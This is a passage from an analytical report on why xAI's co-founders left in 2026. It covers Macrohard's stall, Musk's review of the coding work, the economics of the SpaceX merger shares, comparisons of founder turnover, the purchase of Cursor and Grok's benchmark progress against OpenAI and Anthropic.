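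The speed of these exits casts doubt on Musk's claim in February that he had let go of people who suited a small company and kept those who suited a larger one. If that were so, the people he kept should have lasted for a while. Pohlen, whom he had just chosen to run one of the four divisions, lasted about two weeks, and Zhang lasted about a month. Either Musk misjudged them, he changed his mind about what he needed, or they decided they didn't want the jobs.

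### Macrohard's pause

Macrohard was already in trouble when Pohlen took over. Two of its leaders had left in February, according to a summary of Business Insider's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls as Tesla ramps up a similar AI*. Nearly two dozen engineers had left the project or moved to other teams, more than a dozen of them recently. The project had struggled to scale up, and Musk had criticised its progress.

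None of the reports gives Pohlen's reason for leaving. Sixteen days is too short to build or even repair something like Macrohard, so Musk would have had little new work to judge him on. Pohlen already led the computer-use team, whose field was close to Macrohard's, so he presumably knew roughly what he was taking on. He may have disagreed with Musk about the plan, discovered that he would not have the staff to carry it out, or been planning to leave before he accepted the job.

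By mid-March, Macrohard was reportedly on "pause". *„Macrohard“: Elon Musk announces joint project by xAI and Tesla*, a heise online article that relied on Business Insider, attributes the stall to turnover among Macrohard's leaders and the suspension of a data project with 600 outside workers. Those workers were presumably producing examples of office tasks for the agents to learn from. If so, the remaining engineers had lost a large source of training data as well as their managers.

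A few hours after Business Insider published its report, Musk announced on X that Macrohard was a joint project of xAI and Tesla. Reuters' *Musk unveils joint Tesla-xAI project 'Macrohard', eyes software disruption* (2026) reported the announcement on 12 March. Tesla had been expanding its own agent project, called Digital Optimus after its humanoid robot. Musk may have planned the joint project for some time, but the timing suggests his post was at least partly a response to the article.

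The announcement is consistent with the pause. xAI could have stopped work under its old plan and continued with Tesla's help, and SpaceX still listed Macrohard as under development in June. The announcement does suggest that xAI could no longer easily do the work with its own staff.

Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the stall to the loss of talent. The stall and the exits probably contributed to each other, because engineers are more likely to leave a project their boss keeps criticising, and each exit makes the next deadline harder to meet. In February, the *Financial Times* had reported that Macrohard was falling short of Musk's ambitions. Business Insider's account, based on its own sources, makes that claim considerably more believable.

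### The coding review

On Friday 13 March, the *Financial Times* published a second article about xAI's founders, this time linking their exits directly to Musk's dissatisfaction. According to Reuters' summary, the article reported that Musk had pushed out more founders in a new wave of job cuts because the coding division was underperforming. He had brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit the company.

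Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure* adds that the managers and engineers from Musk's other companies audited individual employees' work and the quality of their projects. xAI then dismissed some people whose work the auditors judged inadequate. Claude Code and Codex were spreading quickly through the software industry, while xAI's coding product had not attracted many paying users or corporate customers.

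The reviewers paid particular attention to xAI's training data, which they considered one cause of the delay in coding. This is plausible, since a coding agent can learn bad habits from faulty examples or from automatic checks that accept broken programs. Rocket engineers might not be the best judges of such data. Engineers from Tesla may have been better placed, since the company trains its own driving software.

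Zhang was the most prominent founder to leave during the review. The Daily Star's *Elon Musk fires more xAI co-founders* reported, citing the newspaper's sources, that Musk blamed him for the problems with the coding product and took away his main duties before he left. Zhang confirmed on X on Thursday 12 March that he was leaving.

The outlets relaying this article described Zhang's exit differently. Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that he had told colleagues of his decision to resign. Reuters wrote that Musk had pushed founders out, and The Daily Star used "fires" in its headline. All three descriptions are compatible if Zhang resigned after Musk had taken away most of his responsibilities. A reader who saw only one of them could easily misunderstand who had made the decision.

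It is less clear whether Zhang deserved the blame. His responsibilities seem to have been very broad. Il Sole 24 Ore called him the head of pretraining, The Daily Star wrote that he led Imagine, and Business Insider gave him both Imagine and Grok Code. He may have held these jobs one after another. If he held them all at once, he was responsible for the underlying model, a video generator and a coding product that was supposed to match Claude Code, and Musk had given him that workload or at least allowed it.

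Kroiss had also been given a larger role in the coding work only a month before, and Musk had been moving engineers between projects since the previous summer. Musk believed Zhang was to blame, but a weak coding product could have come from bad data, a weak pretrained model or frequent changes of plan.

The reports say less about Dai, one of the most senior members of the technical staff, who had worked on Grok Code and left in the same week as Zhang. Reuters referred to founders in the plural, so the *Financial Times* probably counted Dai among those Musk had pushed out, but the reports give details of blame and lost duties only for Zhang.

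### "Not built right first time around"

On the day Zhang confirmed his exit, Musk wrote on X that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported the post the next day. The post is unusual for the owner of a company valued at $250 billion five weeks earlier, and it gives the *Financial Times*'s account some support that doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

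The post also fits badly with what Musk said at the all-hands in February, that the people leaving had suited xAI's early stage and the company had outgrown them. By March, he was saying that the early stage had gone wrong and xAI needed rebuilding from the foundations, which is odd if the founders were good at building a young company. Musk could answer that different people had caused different problems, but he had clearly become much more critical of what xAI had done before 2026.

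Musk also criticised xAI's hiring. He wrote that the company had turned away many talented people over the years, some without an interview, and he apologised to them. He and a colleague were going through old applications to find promising candidates. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, recruiters were also contacting rejected candidates, often with better financial terms than before. xAI had already hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. These hires suggest that coding was Musk's main concern, and not just an excuse for removing founders he disliked.

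Musk compared the rebuilding of xAI with what he had done at Tesla. In 2008 he ousted Martin Eberhard, a Tesla founder and former chief executive, and another founder, Marc Tarpenning, left soon afterwards. According to Business Insider, Tesla had two more chief executives before Musk took the job. Tesla eventually became the world's most valuable car company.

The comparison with Tesla helps explain how Musk treats founders, but it is too favorable to him. At Tesla he could blame the company's troubles on the executives he replaced, but he had been in charge of xAI from the beginning. He had helped choose the people who built it and had set many of their priorities, so if it was built wrong, he was partly responsible. Tesla also had few rivals in electric cars at the time, while xAI was rebuilding as OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing better models.

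### Kroiss and Nordeen

After Zhang's exit, only Kroiss and Nordeen remained, and both reported directly to Musk. On Wednesday 25 March, Business Insider reported that Kroiss had told people he was leaving. Nordeen left on Friday 27 March, according to AI News' *Elon Musk's last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026), which cites Business Insider.

Kroiss's exit is easy to overlook because the news came from people he had told, not a public announcement. His last working day is uncertain, so he may have stayed at xAI a little longer than the order of the reports suggests. He still belongs on the list because Business Insider counted Nordeen as the eighth founder to leave in under three months, which is correct only if Kroiss had already gone. The other six were Yang, Wu, Ba, Pohlen, Dai and Zhang.

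The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) also reported that Kroiss was leading the pretraining team by the time he left. Less than two weeks earlier, Il Sole 24 Ore had described Zhang as the head of pretraining. One of these descriptions may be imprecise, or Kroiss may have inherited the work when Musk took it from Zhang. In that case, he had become responsible in about six weeks for steadying the coding work and then for training the underlying model. None of the reports says that Musk blamed him, and he could have quit because he was tired of the job, without any further pressure.

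Nordeen's exit looks much more like a dismissal. xAI abruptly cut off his access to company systems, and he disappeared from the group chat that Musk shared with hundreds of engineers. He made no announcement, but later posted a photograph of a hiking trail captioned "Touching some grass", internet slang for going outside and taking a break from screens.

Companies sometimes cut off an employee who has just resigned, especially one with access to valuable secrets. But Nordeen had been one of Musk's closest deputies and would normally have needed time to hand over his work. Several insiders were surprised, and a former colleague told Business Insider, "I thought he'd go down with the ship." The article reports no disagreement between him and Musk.

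A poor coding product can't easily explain why Nordeen left. He had helped Musk take over Twitter in 2022, and Wayt described him as Musk's de facto chief of staff. He may have helped set up teams or pass on Musk's orders, but training a better Grok was other people's job. Musk might have wanted a new deputy for the rebuilt company, or the two might have fallen out over something else.

### What March adds to the explanation for Ba's exit

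The *Financial Times*'s February article left open whether the tensions caused Ba's resignation. Its March article gave a much fuller account of Zhang's exit, reporting that xAI's coding product lagged behind its rivals', that Musk blamed Zhang and took away his main duties, and that Zhang then left. If the newspaper's sources were right, at least one founder lost his job as a direct result of xAI's failure to catch up.

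This makes the February explanation more believable and probably changes its meaning. The pressure on Zhang came through a demotion, whereas a first reading of the February reports could suggest researchers quitting because Musk's demands had worn them out. Ba and Wu had also lost part of their roles before they left, so something similar may have happened to them. If so, Musk began in February to remove leaders he considered too slow and continued in March, and his remarks about early and late stages were a polite description of those removals.

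The comparison between Zhang and Ba has limits. The same newspaper published both articles, perhaps with some of the same sources. Zhang had a particular product that Musk could call a failure, while Ba's responsibilities were wider. Musk may also have become harsher between the two articles, because he had lost several senior people, Macrohard had stalled and the share sale was approaching. His treatment of Zhang in March is decent evidence of how he deals with disappointment, but it can't establish what he said to Ba a month earlier.

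The eight exits of early 2026 also can't count as eight independent signs of the same cause. When Ba and Wu left in February, xAI still had the same rivals and much the same targets, but two fewer experienced leaders. Kroiss and Zhang had to take on more of the technical work, and either could have failed at, or tired of, a job that would have been manageable if Ba and Wu had stayed. The February exits may therefore have caused some of the March ones, whatever made Ba and Wu leave.

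## Could money or ordinary turnover explain the exits?

Ba and Wu could have left xAI without any quarrel over Grok. SpaceX had just offered xAI's staff cash for their shares, investors were eager to fund AI start-ups, and well-known researchers were changing employers across the industry. Money and ordinary turnover explain the timing of the exits fairly well, but they explain less well why so many founders left.

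### What happened to xAI's shares

xAI paid its staff partly in shares that vest over time, which means that an employee has to stay for a set period before the shares are fully theirs. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares. Current and former staff could instead take $75.46 in cash for each vested share, if they chose to by 27 February 2026. The two offers were equal in value, because SpaceX put its own shares at $526.59 and 0.1433 × $526.59 is $75.46. Unvested shares became SpaceX shares with the same vesting terms as before and no cash option.

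Suppose a hypothetical founder held a million vested shares and half a million unvested ones. Under the actual merger terms, he could collect about $75.5 million in cash for the vested shares whether or not he still worked at xAI. If he resigned, he would normally lose the unvested shares, worth another $37.7 million. The merger therefore made it easier for him to leave but also gave him a good reason to stay.

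Many current and former xAI employees sold their shares to SpaceX, which had paid $2.4 billion for them by the end of March. Musk was not eligible to sell. Most of the shares were Class B, which carry extra votes and which companies usually reserve for founders and a few early insiders. Some of xAI's founders may well have been among the sellers, but SpaceX did not name any.

The size of Ba's and Wu's holdings is not public either. SpaceX's registration statement lists the shares of its directors, its top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a voting class, and Musk is the only xAI founder listed. All of xAI's Class B common shares together would have made up less than 2% of SpaceX's Class B shares, so another founder could have been extremely rich and still not appear.

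There was also a lot of money left to earn. Just before the merger, 44.6 million of xAI's 123.9 million Class B common shares were still unvested, worth about $3.4 billion at the cash price. If founders held some of these shares, they gave up a lot of money by leaving.

### What the founders knew about selling

SpaceX's plan to list its shares was public by the day of the merger. Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, reported that the company hoped for a valuation above $1 trillion. The Decoder wrote that the listing was planned for later in the year and that xAI's employees could sell their shares back to the company. SpaceX's shares were valued at nearly $527 each, up from the $421 the company had sought in a private sale in December. Wang reported the $75.46 cash price for Reuters the same day, but the source mentioned only "some xAI executives".

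The founders could not yet know when they would be able to sell SpaceX shares on the stock market. SpaceX did not file for its listing until 1 April, and it filed confidentially, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Most listings are followed by a lock-up, a period in which existing shareholders may not sell, so the founders could expect one.

SpaceX set out the terms in June. Most shareholders would be free to sell everything after 180 days, with earlier releases on the way:

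- 20% just after the company's first quarterly results, plus another 10% if the share price had risen enough
- 7% on each of five dates between the 70th and 135th days
- 28% just after the results for the third quarter

SpaceX listed on 12 June, and the first large release of locked-up shares came on 6 August, as Axios' *SpaceX jumps despite big stock unlock* (2026) reported. A founder who chose SpaceX shares in February therefore had to wait about six months to sell any on the market. One who chose cash avoided the wait but missed a gain. SpaceX split each share into five in May and planned to sell the new shares at $135. At that price, the invented founder's million xAI shares would have become SpaceX shares worth about $96.7 million, 28% more than the cash.

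None of these terms gave anyone a reason to leave on a particular day in February. Former employees had the same cash option as current ones, and the lock-up did not depend on whether a shareholder still worked there. If anything, employees had a financial reason to stay until 27 February, because only shares that had vested by then qualified for cash. The merger may have made Ba feel free to leave, but it can't explain why he left on 10 February.

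Some of the later exits match the payout schedule better. Pohlen probably left on 26 or 27 February, at the deadline for choosing cash. Dai and Zhang left in the week of 9 March, when SpaceX was due to pay people who had cashed in options and stock units. But they would have been paid even if they had left earlier, and Musk was reviewing the coding work that week, so the timing may be a coincidence.

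### Why a merger is a common time to leave

People often wait to learn what their shares are worth before deciding whether to leave a start-up. Small (2026), in *Half of Elon Musk's xAI Founding Team Has Now Left the Company*, cited the coming windfall and the ease of raising money for AI start-ups as good reasons for founders to go. He also thought the timing was terrible for xAI, which had a lot of work left before the listing.

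A merger also changes how much a founder can earn from his work. Before the deal, if xAI doubled in value, so did his shares. Afterward, xAI made up $250 billion of a $1.25 trillion company, so doubling its value would raise his shares by only 20% if nothing else changed. Kazemi, the researcher who complained of boredom, made a similar point when he suggested that a small AI company could grow faster than a giant space company.

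In a merger, a founder may lose status as well as potential profit. An xAI founder who had helped start an independent company now worked in one part of a rocket company. The change was smaller at xAI than in most mergers because Musk was in charge before and after. Ba and Wu had reported directly to him for some time, so they were not leaving to escape a new owner.

Under the merger agreement, SpaceX could have refused to complete the deal if xAI had suffered serious harm after signing, but resignations caused by news of the merger did not count as harm. Such exceptions are routine, and the companies planned to close the deal two days after signing it. The exception is good evidence that mergers in general cause people to leave, but it gives no information about xAI's staff in particular.

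### New companies

Some people who left after the merger said they were starting their own AI companies, according to The Verge's *Two more xAI co-founders are among those leaving after the SpaceX merger*. One former employee was founding Nuraline with others from xAI, and Kazemi was starting something he had not yet described. Two founders, Babuschkin and Szegedy, had also taken up other work. Babuschkin had set up his investment firm the previous August, and Szegedy had moved to smaller companies working on mathematics.

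Wu seemed to be considering something similar. In his farewell post, he wrote about what a small team could do with AI, which was a realistic idea in early 2026. Coding agents could already do work that had once needed many engineers, so a few experienced people could hope to build a product without hiring a large staff. They could also raise a lot of money before they had a product. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, reported that Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, had raised about $2 billion in July 2025, three months before it released its first product.

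Small companies have drawbacks for researchers who want to train leading models. Kahn and Goldman wrote that the newer laboratories could struggle to get enough chips and to match the cash pay at Meta or OpenAI. Anyone who left xAI to train a rival to Grok would have lost access to Colossus, one of the largest clusters in the world. Leaving made more sense for someone who planned to build on other companies' models, or who had stopped believing that xAI would make good use of its chips.

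This second possibility makes it hard to tell whether founders left to start new companies or because of the pressure to catch up. A founder who expects his employer to win has less reason to start a company of his own. Wu may have been excited about small teams, tired of chasing OpenAI, or both.

### Greg Yang's illness

Yang's exit in January doesn't fit any of the general explanations. He fell ill with Lyme disease and stepped down before the merger, he had not joined a rival or started a company, and none of the reports mentions a dispute with Musk. The workload may have affected when he became too ill to continue, but Lyme disease is an infection and could have forced him to leave a much less demanding company too.

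A founder who leaves for health reasons can have other reasons too. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left in the summer of 2026, saying that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. No similar report followed Yang's announcement, so there is no good reason to look for a hidden motive.

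### Founder turnover at four laboratories

The simplest way to compare laboratories of different ages is to assume that each loses the same fraction of its remaining founders every year. The formula is:

yearly loss = 1 − (remaining ÷ initial)^(1 ÷ years)

When Ba resigned, 2.58 years after Musk announced xAI, five of the company's eleven founders other than Musk remained. This is an average departure rate of 1 − (5 ÷ 11)^(1 ÷ 2.58), or about 26% a year.

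| Laboratory | Started | Founders counted | Remaining | Years | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2026 | July 2023 | 11, without Musk | 5 | 2.58 | 26% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | December 2015 | 11, with Altman and Musk | 3 | 10.2 | 12% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 2021 | 7 | 7 | About 5 | 0% |
| Thinking Machines, summer 2026 | February 2025 | Uncertain | 4 fewer than at the start | About 1.5 | Uncertain |

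The three founders still at OpenAI were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. Anthropic is usually said to have seven founders, and none was publicly known to have left.

Axios called Weng the fourth Thinking Machines co-founder to leave within a year, after Andrew Tulloch, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz. The company almost certainly started with fewer than about eleven founders, which would mean it was losing them at a faster rate than xAI had by February. So xAI's rate up to that point was high but not unique.

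The comparison with OpenAI is less clear than the table suggests. A ten-year average doesn't show when people left, and several of OpenAI's founders, including Musk and the researcher Andrej Karpathy, had gone by the end of 2018. The yearly rate at which founders left OpenAI in its first three years was therefore well above 12% and may have been close to xAI's.

These groups are also so small that the percentages change a lot with each person counted. If one more founder had left xAI by 10 February, the yearly loss would have been 32%. If Yang counts as still there because he remained an adviser, it was 21%. If Musk counts as a founder, it was 24%. In mid-January, before Yang stepped down, eight of the eleven remained after two and a half years, a yearly loss of 12%, the same as OpenAI's long-run average.

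Until January 2026, xAI was losing founders at a fairly ordinary rate. Kosic, Szegedy and Babuschkin had left over sixteen months for three different kinds of work, and their exits don't require an explanation specific to xAI.

Ordinary turnover explains the exits in the next ten weeks less well. If each founder had a 12% chance of leaving in any year, regardless of what the others did, the chance that six or more of the eleven would have left by 10 February would be about 6%, which is unlikely but could be bad luck. The chance that all eleven would have left by 27 March would be less than one in half a million.

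The founders worked together, had the same boss and received the same offer for their shares, so their decisions were not fully independent and the true chance was much higher than this. But the calculation shows that ordinary turnover, with people leaving one by one for their own reasons, can't explain the exits. Something must have affected most of the founders at once. Candidates include the merger, Musk's dissatisfaction and the effect of each exit on those who remained.

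### Movement between laboratories

The founders left at a time when even senior researchers often changed jobs. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper behind the design of most modern language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his team. Two days later, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on protein structures, announced he was joining Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reported both moves and noted that one major departure can lead to others.

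Start-ups lost people too. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence, which he had founded with OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to join Meta. Meta soon lost some of its own expensive recruits, several of them to OpenAI.

Even a well-reported exit can be hard to classify, as Zoph's departure from Thinking Machines shows. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was hiring him, Metz and another member of Thinking Machines' founding team. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote that he had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, that Murati fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns. Although outsiders know much more about this exit than about Ba's, they still can't say with confidence whether Zoph resigned or Murati dismissed him. By June he had left OpenAI again,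 without a public explanation.

Money was a major reason for these moves. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that people at Thinking Machines were getting "insane packages" to return. Some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. Others feared that AI would soon do much of their work and wanted to earn as much as they could while their skills were still scarce.

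These reasons don't fit xAI's founders very well. Of the six who had left by 10 February, only Kosic is known to have gone to a rival laboratory. Unlike the struggling start-ups, xAI had plenty of chips and a widely used product, and its staff now held shares in a company that would list within months. If researchers were leaving other laboratories to get shares before a listing, xAI's founders should have been easier to keep in February 2026 than a year earlier.

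Axios also reported that researchers consider which company is likely to lead the field and whether they trust the people running it. xAI was weak on the first count because its models were months behind. A founder who left for that reason would look like normal industry turnover, but he would also be leaving because xAI had failed to catch up.

### The timing and the number

Money is a good explanation for why so many exits came after 2 February. The merger put a cash price on everyone's shares at once, so founders who were already considering leaving for different reasons could all go within a few weeks. Money may also explain why Wu and Ba left without naming a new employer, since neither probably needed a salary soon.

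Money is a much less convincing explanation for why nobody stayed. The founders did not have to resign to get their money, and anyone with unvested shares lost out by leaving. Founders who become very rich don't usually all leave their laboratory, either. Anthropic's seven founders were also extremely wealthy on paper, and they kept working there.

The reports on individual exits also suggest that money doesn't fully explain them. A payout may have made it easier for Zhang to accept losing his main duties, but it did not cause Musk to blame him for the coding product.

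## Did xAI catch up after the founders left?

xAI nearly caught up for a few weeks. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 tied OpenAI's best model on the Intelligence Index, a broad test on which xAI had been far behind in February, and scored two points below Anthropic's best. By late October both rivals had pulled away again, and in November Musk said his next model was not as good as Anthropic's.

### New managers

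On 10 April, two weeks after the last founder left, Michael Nicolls, who had been SpaceX's senior vice president for Starlink, became xAI's president. xAI's chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, left in the same reorganisation. In May, Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceX's AI division. xAI laid off another ten people that month and rearranged the Grok team.

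Most of the founders had spent their careers on machine learning, whereas Nicolls had worked on satellites. An experienced manager can set a schedule and settle arguments about priorities, which xAI badly needed if its former employees were right about the company-wide chat. But a manager without that background needs researchers who can tell him when a training run is going wrong, and xAI was still losing them.

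The Information counted more than 50 researchers and engineers, not including the founders, who had worked on Grok and left after SpaceX bought xAI. Meta and Thinking Machines hired some of them. The count includes layoffs and firings as well as resignations, so not all of them quit because of the pressure. It also starts in February, and probably includes some of the researchers who left at about the same time as Ba.

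In July, Bloomberg reported that xAI was still in disorder. According to the summary in *Chaos at xAI* (Elmarhar, 2026), Musk was relying on trusted Starlink executives to steady the company, priorities kept shifting, and many teams' one mission was to catch up with Claude. They treated each major update from Anthropic as the new standard for Grok, and some of their Slack channels were named after Claude. Elmarhar doesn't describe Bloomberg's sources, but many employees would have seen the channel names.

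This resembles a complaint one of The Verge's sources made in February, that xAI was doing what its rivals had already done. xAI was still choosing its goals the same way after the founders left.

### The purchase of Cursor

Musk's most expensive attempt to catch up was buying Cursor, which makes software that helps programmers write code with AI. On 21 April, SpaceX agreed that later in the year it would either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion for joint work. In June, SpaceX chose to buy, and it completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in its own shares. The price was nearly a quarter of what SpaceX had paid for xAI and X together six months earlier. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, is now xAI's chief product officer.

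xAI had a good reason to want outside help. In April, Bloomberg reported that even xAI's own staff frequently used Claude for coding, as Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, recalled. Engineers at an AI company normally have every reason to use its own product, since they can get it free and fix what annoys them.

Cursor also had training data that xAI could not buy from a chipmaker. Its customers write and repair software all day, which produces the records of long tasks that a coding agent learns from. xAI used this data before the purchase was complete. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) quoted Musk's announcement that xAI had given Grok 4.5 supplementary training on Cursor's data. The underlying model had 1.5 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), about three times as many as the model then used on X.

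The purchase had drawbacks besides the price. The Information reported that 45 Cursor employees had left since April, though Cursor was also hiring and its total staff had grown. In August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, citing its experience of Musk's companies breaking contracts. It lifted the restriction on 2 December. Until then, SpaceX risked losing some of the customers it had just acquired, because programmers who preferred OpenAI's models could use them elsewhere.

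### Grok's recovery in the summer

xAI released Grok 4.3 at the end of April, Grok 4.5 on 8 July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August. The table compares Grok with the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on the Intelligence Index at four points in the year.

| 2026 | Grok | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Grok 4: 42 | GPT-5.2: 51 | Claude Opus 4.6: 53 |
| July | Grok 4.5: 54 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 | Claude Fable 5: 60 |
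| August | Grok 4.6: 61 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 | Claude Opus 5: 63 |
| October | Grok 4.7: 50 or less, if tested | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because Artificial Analysis keeps making the test harder. Grok 4.3 scored 53 at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026). By August its score was down to 38, calculated from the 23-point lead over it that Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reported for Grok 4.6. The July score for Claude Fable 5 is inferred from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), which gave the second- and third-highest scores and the gap between first and third.

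Grok's distance from the leader, measured within each row, fell from 11 points in February to six in July and two in August. Grok 4.6 equalled GPT-5.6 Sol about a month after OpenAI released it. In February, xAI was roughly six months behind OpenAI by a different measure. The two lags aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large to be explained by the difference in method.

xAI gained most on agents, where it had been weakest. On the office tasks of GDPval-AA, Grok 4.20 would have won only about 8% of comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Grok 4.5 at 1,543 on a new version of the test and Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,600, which implies that Grok would win about 42%. Grok 4.6 then reached 1,753, behind only Claude Opus 5.

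Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, had also become competitive. Running Grok 4.5, it scored 76 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, level with Codex running GPT-5.5 and just below Claude Code running Fable 5. Four months earlier, Musk had reportedly blamed Zhang for a coding product that few people would pay for. However, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5, the model xAI had matched, within two days.

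Price remained a strength, since Grok 4.6 cost less than half as much per token as Claude Opus 5. It also finished long office tasks in about 53 steps on average, roughly half as many as Claude Opus 5.

The recovery may not have been complete. Forkast pointed out that Grok 4.6 trailed its rivals on pure coding tasks and was the second release in a row without a model card. Some tests had also become too easy to separate the best models. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, in line with the leaders. But it was worse at long jobs than GPT-5.6 Sol, with which it had tied in August, scoring 20.3% to Sol's 37.3% on the much harder version 4.0.

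### Musk's address to Cursor's staff

The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reported that Musk called into a video meeting of Cursor's staff on the day SpaceX announced that it had completed its purchase of Cursor, two or three days after the release of Grok 4.6. He told them that xAI, SpaceX's AI unit, had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing. According to Pearl, the article drew on five anonymous insiders, and Musk also praised Anthropic and contrasted the AI unit with Tesla and SpaceX, which he called dominant.

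Musk's remarks seem to conflict with the test scores from the same week, but he may have been talking about more than the quality of the model. He said that Grok was not the leader in its market, and a market leader also needs customers. Programmers who had spent a year with Claude Code would not all switch because Grok had gained five points on an index. Musk may also have been trying to motivate people who had just become rich from the sale of their company.

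According to Pearl, Musk said AI models would certainly become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX needed to build the technology before other companies did. Kim's lawsuit attributes a similar view to Ba. If Musk believes this, he would probably have pressed his researchers to catch up even if xAI had been profitable.

### The autumn

Musk had high hopes for the next model. In mid-August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", Axios reported. It arrived on 21 September, after more than five weeks. xAI had given it a larger base model and a longer course of reinforcement learning, with more problems that take many hours to complete. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reported these results, as percentages except for AA-Briefcase, which uses a rating:

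| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 40.4 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 65.2 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0 | 64.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (long office tasks) | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 20.3 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
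| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.5 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Grok 4.7 clearly improved on Grok 4.6 in every row. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five of the seven tests and Claude Fable 5.1 on three. But Musk's prediction was wrong even by xAI's own figures, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when he made it and still beat Grok 4.7 on two tests.

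OpenAI and Anthropic then moved ahead. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, with harder tests and more questions that developers can't see in advance. The two companies' models took the first five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50 points, eight behind Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7 had been released five weeks earlier, so if Artificial Analysis tested it, it scored 50 or less. No Grok model led any of the nine tests in the index. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the best score was 67%, from the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with the 38% xAI had reported for Grok 4.7 a month before.

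The next Grok was late. On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and begun reinforcement learning, and that he was not impressed with its current state (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). The delay was partly because xAI had replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used tools for training and running models, with its own programs in C and C++. This took six to eight months and involved engineers who had written software for Starlink and the Starship rocket, according to the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

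The same day, someone asked Musk on X whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. He said it could not, and called Anthropic's model a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should be able to beat it, perhaps in another two or three months. xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 but still had not done so on 7 December, when several versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing.

Grok 4.7 was therefore still xAI's newest finished model in early December. It was considerably better than anything xAI had in February, but its rivals had improved too. If Grok was no higher than sixth in October, the eight-point gap that month was closer to February's 11 points than to August's two. A point on the new index may not equal a point on the old one, so these figures don't show exactly how much of the gap xAI closed.

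### Renting chips to rivals

In May, SpaceX began renting part of its computing capacity to other AI companies, including Anthropic, which its engineers were trying to catch. Between May and October, Anthropic signed and amended several agreements worth up to $120.5 billion in total and running into 2029. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which was due in December. These figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, according to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report.

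Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029. SpaceX gave the price as $920 million a month in a June filing. But in November, the *New York Times* reported that Google was paying about $800 million a month, according to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) and other coverage.

The two figures probably describe different things. The $920 million is the monthly price in the contract. In November, Google was in its second month as a customer and may not have had all its chips yet. If it pays in proportion to what SpaceX has delivered, $800 million would cover about 96,000 of the 110,000 chips. SpaceX might also have discounted the first months, or the newspaper's sources may have given a rough figure from memory. The filing is the better guide to the value of the whole contract, which would be about $30.4 billion over 33 months. At $800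 million a month, the total would be about $4 billion lower.

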